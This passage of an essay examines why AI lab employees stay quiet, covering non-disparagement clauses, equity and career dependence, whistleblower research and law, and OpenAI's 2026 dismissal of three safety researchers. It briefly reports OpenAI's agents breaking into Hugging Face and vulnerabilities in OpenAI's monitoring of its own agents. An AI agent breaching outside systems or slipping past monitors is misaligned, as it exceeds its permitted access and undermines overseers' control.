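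OpenAI's release of its former staff from the clause was a rough test of whether the clause alone had been silencing many critics. If it had, many of them should have spoken up afterward. Some did, but Piper wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of those who got the email made no immediate public comment. The clause was therefore probably not the main thing keeping most of them quiet. They may still have had complaints but stayed quiet because of NDAs and career worries.

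### Anthropic's concealed agreements

Anthropic also used some of the same clauses. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that private information made him confident the company had offered at least one employee a significant amount of money to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity.

Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing these terms since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms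 against people who raised safety concerns. He also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them.

Habryka called that last part "a straightforward lie", because he knew of agreements that explicitly banned any mention of them. Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed one when he left Anthropic in 2022 after six months there, and he published the wording. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, with exceptions for reporting crimes and for whistleblowing under British law. Both also had to keep secret the "terms and existence of this agreement" and what led to his departure. Read literally, this went further than OpenAI's concealment clause, because someone bound by it could hardly explain why they had left.

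McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. His first comment would have left many readers with a milder impression. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about the explicit agreements.

In other respects, Anthropic treated Nanda much better than OpenAI treated its departing employees. He received new money for signing and had no equity at risk, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him. Severance agreements usually go to people who are dismissed or laid off, and another former employee, who left in June 2023, said Anthropic had not offered him one. A startup founder in the same discussion said both of his severance templates, one from a law firm and one from an investor, had non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Anthropic may have used such clauses more from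 thoughtlessness than bad intent, but they made a former employee's silence similarly hard for outsiders to interpret.

Anthropic released Nanda from both clauses when he asked. He then wrote that he didn't "really have anything too disparaging to say". He was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety jobs to friends, but he worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between labs. Readers would have been wrong to take his earlier silence as a sign of either full approval or a scandal. His view resembles that of the mildly dissatisfied eBay buyers, who almost never left a rating.

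Outside pressure may have caused the change. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critique of Anthropic, says the company changed course only after the criticism of OpenAI. The dates are consistent with this, since 1 June was two weeks after Piper's first story. They also show that Anthropic had started the change before Habryka's post, although it had not announced it.

### Terms in 2025 and 2026

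Anthropic has since committed in writing not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage staff, former staff or job candidates from "publicly raising safety concerns". The commitment is in the current text of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026. Any non-disparagement clause the company does use must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

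This commitment deals with the worst feature of the old agreements, but Anthropic can still ask people not to disparage it on subjects other than safety, and the two can be hard to separate. For example, "The chief executive ignores bad news" might be a safety concern or an insult. The commitment also doesn't narrow NDAs, and the company can amend the policy as long as it publishes the change.

OpenAI's change in May 2024 applied to its standard exit papers, so individually negotiated departures could still have different terms. David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic in October 2026 suggests that at least one person who left recently was free to criticise the company harshly.

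Less is public about the exit terms at other labs. Two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. One commenter on the LessWrong post said they were under a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and called it "way more normal" than OpenAI's terms.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, though not over AI safety. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book because of a clause in her 2017 severance agreement. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. The case shows that former employees have reason to worry about such clauses, and that a company can draw attention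 to a critic by trying to silence her.

Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, resigned in February 2025 after a dispute over a post in which he ranked AI models for coding. His personal ranking put the company's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, giving as its reason that the post confirmed Grok 3's existence. If his account is right, the company applied a confidentiality rule to a post that was mostly opinion.

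### What a canary can show

People under a concealment clause can't say that they are bound, so some LessWrong users tried asking former employees with no non-disparagement agreement to say so publicly. Such a statement is called a non-disparagement canary, after the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company deletes the notice, and readers can infer that it received one.

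*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* introduced the idea with a list of former OpenAI staff. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported being released from it. It raised particular concern about people who had moved into AI policy or safety evaluation, where the public relies on them to judge labs frankly.

A canary is good evidence that the person is free of non-disparagement terms, unless they are lying. They may still have an NDA, equity in the company, or friends who work there.

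The absence of a canary is much harder to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks a former employee is equally likely to be bound or free, and that nobody who is bound posts a canary. If only 10% of free people post one, silence is about 1.1 times as likely from a bound person as from a free one. This likelihood ratio should raise the reader's estimate that the employee is bound from 50% to only 53%. If 90% of free people posted canaries, the ratio would be 10, and the estimate should rise to 91%.

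The OpenAI list was much closer to the first case. Three people whom the compilers had originally singled out for concern had never signed. Piper was in touch with about half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the release, and all said OpenAI had since freed them. The only people she had heard from who were still bound had mutual agreements.

Few of the people who were free to criticize their former employer said so publicly. One of them explained that his email released him from the non-disparagement clause but apparently not from the duty to keep the clause secret. He asked OpenAI for permission to mention it and received it, but would have been more hesitant without that permission. Others may not have seen the list or may not have wanted the attention. Public statements of this freedom, called canaries, would be much more informative if policy and evaluation jobs routinely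 required them, because a missing one would then stand out.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the securities complaint

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind signatories, was still bound by his concealed agreement with Anthropic.

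The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, and many risks from AI are not yet regulated. They asked companies not to ban criticism over risks or punish it by withholding vested equity, and to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

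Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The criticism is fair, but the lack of detail is weak evidence that the group had seen nothing alarming. People with general worries and no damning facts would write a letter like this, but so would people who had seen something alarming and were under NDAs.

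In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. Companies may not impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips, which can reach 30% of the penalties it collects. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

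The exit papers support these allegations only in part. A departing employee who signed them could still file charges with any federal or state agency and give it information, but gave up any money from an agency's case. This waiver may not have covered SEC rewards, since the SEC pays those out of its own fund and one version of the waiver applies only to money "from OpenAI". The complaint also covered other contracts, such as those signed by current employees. Laws against retaliation may help someone who reports to a regulator, but they do much less for a former employee who wants to warn job candidates.

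### What confidentiality can justify

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a lab trained its latest model. Details of a security weakness could help someone steal the model, and a full account of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. A ban on leaks can also improve safety culture, because a researcher may be less willing to tell a meeting that a launch looks unsafe if she expects to read her words in a newspaper.

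These reasons justify an NDA that covers specific secrets and, more debatably, one that covers who said what in internal discussions, but not one that treats all of a company's practices and philosophies as confidential. A lab could let former staff say that managers had overruled the safety team before a launch without letting them reveal the test results or the model's design. Some US states already limit secrecy about harassment, and OpenAI's exit papers made an exception for it, so narrower agreements are workable.

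Trade secrets and security can't justify a non-disparagement clause, because an NDA already protects them. The clause adds a ban on negative opinions and on repeating public facts. Its best defence is that a fired employee may give a one-sided account in public, and the company may be unable to answer without exposing private information about that person or their colleagues. Paying someone not to complain about their own dismissal is reasonable if they can turn the money down. A lifetime ban that also covers what the company does years after they left is much harder to defend.

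Companies can reasonably keep the size of a severance payment secret, since the next person to leave would otherwise demand the same amount. But that is no reason to hide a departing employee's promise not to criticise the company. If the promise is legitimate, people reading what the employee says about the company should be able to take it into account. A company also can't claim to be buying silence when it makes people sign to keep pay they have already earned.

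Labs could also let staff correct the record without revealing secrets. The METR-linked signer liked a proposal by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. Under it, a company would underline certain public statements, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that the company would have to display next to those statements. A promise to pause development at a certain level of capability would be a good statement to underline, because an employee who knew that managers did not intend to keep it could say so without disclosing anything about the model.

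## Financial and career dependence on the labs

Most of the former staff whom OpenAI released from their non-disparagement agreements still said nothing in public. NDAs may explain some of that silence, but people who have signed nothing may also keep quiet because they rely on a lab, or on people close to it, for income, references, research access or future jobs. This dependence extends to academics and non-profit staff who have never worked at a lab. It should make critics less likely to speak publicly, but not people who would praise the labs.

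### Shares and who may sell them

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the shares tied to staff options and stock units at $232.5 billion at that price, or a mean of about $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The typical employee has much less, because early employees pull up the mean, holders of options have to pay to turn them into shares, and much of the pool has probably not vested. Still, a tenth of the mean is more than most people earn in a lifetime. Ordinary pay is also high. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) gives that figure as the cost per person each month.

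If a safety researcher with the mean holding published an essay that lowered Anthropic's value by 0.1%, she would lose about $44,000 on paper, and the whole staff would lose about $232 million. Most essays probably don't move the price at all, so I doubt many people keep quiet just to protect the value of their own shares. She may worry more about annoying her colleagues, or about being fired, since she would normally lose her unvested shares along with the job.

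Outsiders also can't always tell whether employees support a lab's leaders out of loyalty or financial interest. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Staff had been waiting for a share sale that would have valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put it in doubt. People may have signed because they trusted Altman, because everyone around them was signing, or because they wanted the sale to go ahead.

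Once employees have sold shares, they can criticize their lab at less financial risk. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, and a researcher with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose her job. If equity is an important reason for silence, criticism should be rarest just before a share sale and more common afterwards.

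A private company also has a lot of control over employees' share sales. Company-organised offers are the main way for staff to turn shares into cash, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. OpenAI held a $1.5 billion sale in 2024 and a $6.6 billion one in October 2025. In the latest, which the site reported in August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. A former employee who hopes to sell shares in the next sale has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even without a threat like the one in OpenAI's old exit papers.

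A stock market listing weakens this control, because shareholders can then sell to anyone. Anthropic considered making all rank-and-file staff sell through preset trading plans after its listing, according to AskFuzz (2026), which cites The Information. Such plans, a common precaution against insider trading, fix sales in advance. They would give managers much less power over a critic than a private company has when it decides whom to invite to a share sale.

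### References, visas, access, grants and friends

Only a few companies train frontier models, and their researchers often move between them, so a hiring manager at one lab can easily ask a friend at another for an informal reference. An answer such as "brilliant, but a bit political" could end an application without the candidate finding out. Nobody writes these conversations down, so outsiders can't tell how often they happen, but believing they might happen is enough to make a researcher more careful.

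**Work visas.** A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. If her employer is also sponsoring her for permanent residence, she may have to restart part of that process. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) cites research on an immigration enforcement programme that made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about bad working conditions, after which injury rates rose. Visa risk should also make an AI researcher less willing to complain, though the effect is probably smaller because she has far better alternatives than most of those workers.

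**Models and computing power.** Someone who studies unreleased models can't continue that work after leaving the lab, and a university is unlikely to have enough computing power to build comparable models. Academics who use public models also depend on the labs. Bommasani and colleagues report that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to punish independent evaluation done in the public interest, a protection known as a safe harbour.

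Several large donors to AI safety work have invested in labs. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, invested too. A non-profit that wants their money, or hopes for donations from newly rich Anthropic staff, may hesitate to criticize the company even if no donor has asked it to hold back. But donors who invest in a lab do not always shield it from criticism. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which publishes critical ratings of Anthropic and its rivals.

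Many people in AI safety studied together, worked together or married each other, so someone who writes that a lab's safety team has no influence may be criticizing a friend who runs it. This can deter public criticism even from people who have no money at stake, including those who left the field years ago, though they may still say what they think in private.

### Why staff may praise a lab sincerely

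Fear is one reason people working at a lab might sound happier with it than outsiders expect. Another is that sceptics may never join and unhappy employees may leave.

Suppose a lab makes offers to 1,000 researchers, half of whom think its safety culture is poor. If 10% of these sceptics and 60% of the others accept, the lab gains 50 sceptics and 300 optimists. Over the next two years, 60% of the sceptics and 20% of the optimists leave, and nobody changes their mind. That leaves 20 sceptics and 240 optimists, so about 8% of the remaining staff have a negative view, compared with 50% of the people who received offers, even though everyone can speak freely and nobody has lied.

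An anonymous staff survey would correct for fear but not for this kind of selection. In the example, it would correctly show that 8% of current staff were critical. If the survey also included everyone who had left, the figure would be 50 out of 350, or 14%.

Sceptics who turned down an offer never saw the lab from the inside, so their absence leaves fewer doubters on the staff, but no inside knowledge is lost. The 30 sceptics who left had worked there, and if they leave quietly, the public record loses some of its best-informed critics. They may have been wrong about the lab, and the optimists who stayed may understand it better.

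Selection can also make staff more critical than average. Some people take safety jobs at a lab because they are worried about what it is doing and hope to change it. The Anthropic employees who publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning in September 2026 may have joined for this reason.

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how departures can keep a bad organisation from improving. Members who dislike how it is changing can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to fix it, which he called voice. He argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries for freight because the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries. Losing their business did the railway little financial harm because the state covered its losses.

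A lab with rich investors and a long list of applicants may be in a similar position. When its most safety-conscious researchers leave, it can replace them, possibly with people who are less concerned about safety. Hirschman thought loyalty could slow such departures because loyal people are more likely to stay and argue. He also thought their complaints would carry more weight if managers believed they might leave.

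The public does not necessarily hear what employees say inside a company, though. A researcher who spends a year arguing with managers about a launch may have a lot of influence, while outsiders may hear only that she enjoys her job. Some labs give staff a more formal say. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to issue employees other than the co-founders a special class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited matters. The results could reveal something about staff opinion if the company published them.

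### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

There is no good data on what happens to people who criticise AI labs, but economists have studied employees who exposed fraud. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales searched news archives to find out who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets.

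Employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds in one study, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties as a result. Many said something like "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". According to a summary of the research on ProMarket, an economics site, friends and colleagues shunned some of them.

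The 82% figure is less reliable than it looks. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, point out that it comes from 17 people, so it represents about 14 of them. It also relies on the whistleblowers' own allegations. Some had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether they were fired for speaking up or spoke up in revenge for being fired. But the figure may also understate retaliation, because the study includes only people who decided that speaking was worth it, and those who expected the worst punishment probably stayed silent.

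Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group and found milder consequences. They used more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue companies for defrauding the US government and keep part of the money recovered. They traced up to 1,168 employees who had filed these lawsuits. More than a third of the employees reported being fired, and only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation. But in the long run, their annual income was only about 8.6%, or $6,500, below that of similar colleagues at the same companies. The researchers estimated income from people's neighbourhoods, which could easily miss a pay cut for someone who didn't move.

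They also found career profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers. Of these, 52% moved to a job as good as the old one or better, 10% moved to a worse one, and 21% became self-employed. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile online, so actual outcomes could be somewhat worse. About 35% changed industry. This might be a nuisance for an accountant, but a safety researcher who has to leave AI loses the work she trained for.

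Whistleblowers in this group could also expect a reward of about $140,000 on average, which would cover many years of the income loss. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are often available, compared with 14% in other industries. A researcher who says that her lab neglects safety usually gets no reward unless the conduct is also fraud.

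### Fewer complaints when jobs are scarce

Dahl and Knepper studied how workers' alternatives to their current job affect their willingness to complain about sexual harassment at work in the United States. In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 workers report harassment each year, but only 1 in 11,000 file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible. That is about one charge for every 390 people affected, although many of the incidents would not meet the legal definition of harassment.

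Nobody can count the complaints that people decide not to make, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the strength of the complaints that people did make. If losing a job becomes more costly, victims with weaker cases should be the first to stop filing, and a larger share of the remaining complaints should have merit. The agency counts a complaint as having merit if the company settles, the worker withdraws it after receiving benefits, or investigators find reasonable cause.

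Across industries and states between 2000 and 2016, when unemployment rose by one percentage point, the probability that a sexual harassment charge had merit rose by roughly 0.5–0.7% of its usual level. This small effect fits with national Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace", which rose steeply during the Great Recession while the number of formal charges barely changed.

A stronger test came from North Carolina, which in July 2013 lowered its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and shortened the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20. With a smaller safety net, workers had more to fear from retaliation. The share of charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points from a base of about 21%, relative to other Southern states that had not changed their programmes.

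The results assume that harassment did not become more severe for some unrelated reason. It might also have become more severe because harassers noticed that victims were less likely to report them, which would be a further harm caused by silence. Either way, the study is good evidence that a weaker safety net leads people to keep quiet about things they would otherwise report. The annual number of charges could have been falsely reassuring, since it fell by 37% between 2000 and 2015, while the proportion involving retaliation rose from 52% to 72%.

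### Are AI researchers an exception?

By the same logic, one would expect AI researchers to be unusually outspoken, because a well-known researcher who falls out with one lab can soon find a job at another, as Leike did.

But a researcher's best alternatives are often at other labs, which may not want to hire someone who publishes criticism of her employer. Workers in North Carolina, by contrast, could qualify for unemployment benefits without a reputation for discretion. Many researchers probably want labs to trust them, as the METR-linked signer did.

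Demand for lab employees' skills is also uneven. An engineer who can make training runs cheaper has many possible employers, while someone who writes risk reports or works on internal governance may have only a handful. A university or government institute might hire either of them, but it can't match the pay. If another lab makes a good offer, it is easiest to accept it and leave politely. Good alternatives make it safer to complain, but they also make it easier to leave without complaining, as Hirschman's railway example shows.

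I think AI researchers are a partial exception to this dependence. Those who are senior, already rich and not on a work visa have less to fear than almost any other employees, so I expect them to be heavily represented among public critics. Outsiders are much less likely to hear from a junior researcher whose visa depends on her first job. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reasons for it, may have made researchers like her more cautious.

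### What the law protects

Laws against retaliation could lower the cost of speaking, but each of the main ones for AI protects only certain people, reports and recipients:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
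| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and some others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed US federal law | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal agencies, Congress |

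SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The law's special whistleblower protections don't cover engineers outside the safety staff, but an older California law protects any employee who reports suspected illegality to the government or to a manager.

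The EU rules protect more kinds of people, and they allow someone to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act applies to American companies that sell models in Europe, but the EU rules are harder to use from California, where a researcher fired by a lab would probably need an American law to get her job back.

This still leaves a lot of careless conduct uncovered. The "Right to Warn" signatories objected to laws that focus on illegal activity, and their objection still holds. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a lab that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may break no law. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework can now be illegal. But a company can write a vague framework, or change it as long as it publishes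 its reasons.

Much of what makes a safety culture bad breaks no rule. A lab may give its safety team too little computing power, promote people who ship quickly, or listen politely to warnings and ignore them. Legislators have some reason to leave such things out, because a court can decide whether a company missed a reporting deadline but would struggle to judge whether managers took a concern seriously enough. The proposed federal law would go furthest, because it covers failures to respond to a danger even when they are legal. The danger would still have to be substantial and specific, so a researcher who only thinks her managers are careless might not qualify.

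None of the three gives an employee a general right to tell journalists or job candidates what she thinks of her lab, so the three would improve the public record mainly if regulators published what they learned.

Evidence from other industries on whether such laws work is mixed. Dahl and Knepper cite a study in which serious workplace injuries fell by 12% in states that adopted whistleblower protections in the 1970s and 1980s. Dyck and colleagues found no such benefit after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees who reported corporate fraud. The share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%, though the researchers had only a couple of years of data and several other rules changed around then. One of their explanations is that the law protected a whistleblower's current job but could not stop colleagues from ostracising her or managers from passing her over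 for promotion. An AI researcher would have the same problem, and a law also could not make former colleagues recommend her for other jobs.

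## Unequal power to answer criticism

A critic who accepts the career risk may still lose the argument, because the company can often reply with evidence or assertions that she can't see, use or contest. Such a dispute is an asymmetric rebuttal.

Suppose a researcher resigns and writes that managers ignored her team's warnings before a launch. The company replies that senior staff reviewed every warning and that she saw only part of the process. She lost access to the meeting notes on her last day, and quoting them from memory would break her NDA. The company might be telling the truth, but readers have no way to find out.

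### When the company has the advantage

A company has an advantage in answering criticism if it holds the evidence, is free to describe it without showing it, faces a critic who must keep it confidential, and reaches more people than the critic does. These conditions often hold for AI labs, but each has exceptions.

A lab owns its emails, logs and test results, but people sometimes take copies. Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which made her claims much harder to dismiss. When Altman said he had not known about the threat in OpenAI's exit papers, reporters could compare his statement with documents he had signed. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records.

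Companies can usually describe evidence without showing it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR reported vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones affecting the live system. METR said it had not evaluated that claim, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The patches may work, but the only public evidence that they do is OpenAI's statement.

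Confidentiality restricts insiders much more than outsiders. A critic who compares two versions of a published safety policy can quote every line of both, and the company can't easily claim that secret evidence changes their meaning. The company's advantage is greatest in disputes about internal events, which provide most of the evidence about safety culture.

The claim about audiences is the weakest of the four. Journalists are interested in people who leave AI labs, and a well-known critic can get as much coverage as the company's reply. Sometimes a powerful ally answers for the critic. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Mira Murati, who runs the startup Thinking Machines, told her staff in January 2026 that she had dismissed her co-founder Barret Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI had just hired him. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told the company's staff that Murati had fired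 Zoph two days after he said he might leave. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, but Zoph had a company much larger than Thinking Machines to answer the accusation, which few safety researchers can count on.

### When the company can't answer

Sometimes the company is the one that has to keep quiet. A dismissed employee can give her version on social media the same evening, while the company's lawyers will probably advise it to say nothing. If the company accuses her of misconduct it can't prove, she can sue for defamation. California's constitutional right to privacy also applies to private employers, and state law makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to stop a former employee from finding work. A full explanation might also expose colleagues who gave evidence, or repeat the secret she supposedly leaked.

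A lack of detail is therefore weak evidence that a company has something to hide. But these laws still let it decline to discuss individual employees, as many companies do, instead of making a vague accusation. Saying publicly that an employee broke the rules, without saying how, damages her reputation and gives her nothing specific to disprove. Still, a company might reasonably feel forced to make such an accusation once a newspaper has the story, since readers could take "no comment" as an admission that it fired a whistleblower.

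### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI was in this position in October 2026. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

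OpenAI said the same day that its investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they posted online. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site that had written about the model on 1 September. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals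 to justify cutting METR off or giving outside auditors less access.

Each of them also described the reason that OpenAI had given for the dismissal:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sending them out |
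| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked |

OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that a research leader, whom OpenAI did not name, had sent staff a memo about the dispute the day before the letter appeared. METR declined to comment.

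The dispute shows how much the size of each side's audience can change. For the first week, the public had only OpenAI's account, and CBS put the company's accusation in its headline. After the letter, NPR's headline was about the researchers' doubts. The researchers were at a greater disadvantage inside OpenAI. Wang wrote that people there were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us". She could not read the rumours or answer them in the company's channels, even though the people hearing them were former colleagues who might one day be asked for a reference.

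The Journal reported more details on 22 October. At meetings that September, OpenAI's security staff had wanted each researcher to unlock his or her own phone and then show them any chats on the messaging app Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the story, says the company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The investigation reportedly began as a search for the source of an article about Astra. Some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for such use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

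### What an outsider can conclude

OpenAI has not published the messages, named the rules or described what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. The researchers have not published anything that would show their messages were harmless, and they may be unable to, since some of the messages have probably disappeared and the rest could contain confidential material.

The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. Korbak could have had the job of talking to METR and still have sent something through a channel that OpenAI prohibited. OpenAI could also have found a real but minor breach and punished it much more harshly than usual because the researchers had become inconvenient. In that case, OpenAI's statement about broken rules and the researchers' claim that the reason was a pretext would both be true.

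OpenAI's general accusation does little to distinguish between these possibilities, because the company would probably have made it in either case. The disappearing messages are slight evidence for OpenAI's version. People who share secrets have a reason to use them, but so do people who work in computer security or value their privacy. Free Press Journal also reports that a few weeks earlier police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room where executives talked. After that, the company might well have become stricter about leaks for reasons unrelated to safety advocacy.

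All three worked on safety and had argued for openness, which may seem suspicious, but people who work with outside evaluators also have more opportunities than most to send something they shouldn't. The best evidence of a pretext would be that OpenAI had treated other staff more leniently for the same conduct. The dismissals would look like retaliation if engineers who discussed unreleased models with friends on Signal got only a warning. If those engineers also lost their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much more plausible. OpenAI could publish figures on how it punishes such breaches without identifying anyone.

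An outsider can be more confident about the effect on other employees. Korbak says he never learned which of his messages to METR had crossed the line. His former colleagues may not know either, so it is safest for them to talk to METR less. This would happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. SB 53 offers them little reassurance, since it protects reports to managers and public authorities, but not to a private evaluator.

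So far OpenAI does not seem to have used the case to end outside evaluation. In late October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and by 19 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, was describing its "new somewhat embedded evaluators". This is some evidence against the researchers' most specific fear. It isn't evidence about why they were dismissed, or about whether employees now speak as freely to the evaluators as Korbak did.

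### The Aschenbrenner case

In an earlier case, The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had also worked on safety for a time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked.

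Aschenbrenner gave his side in June in a long podcast interview, which the blogger Mowshowitz went through in detail in *OpenAI #8*. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for very advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies and shared it with board members. He said OpenAI told him this memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

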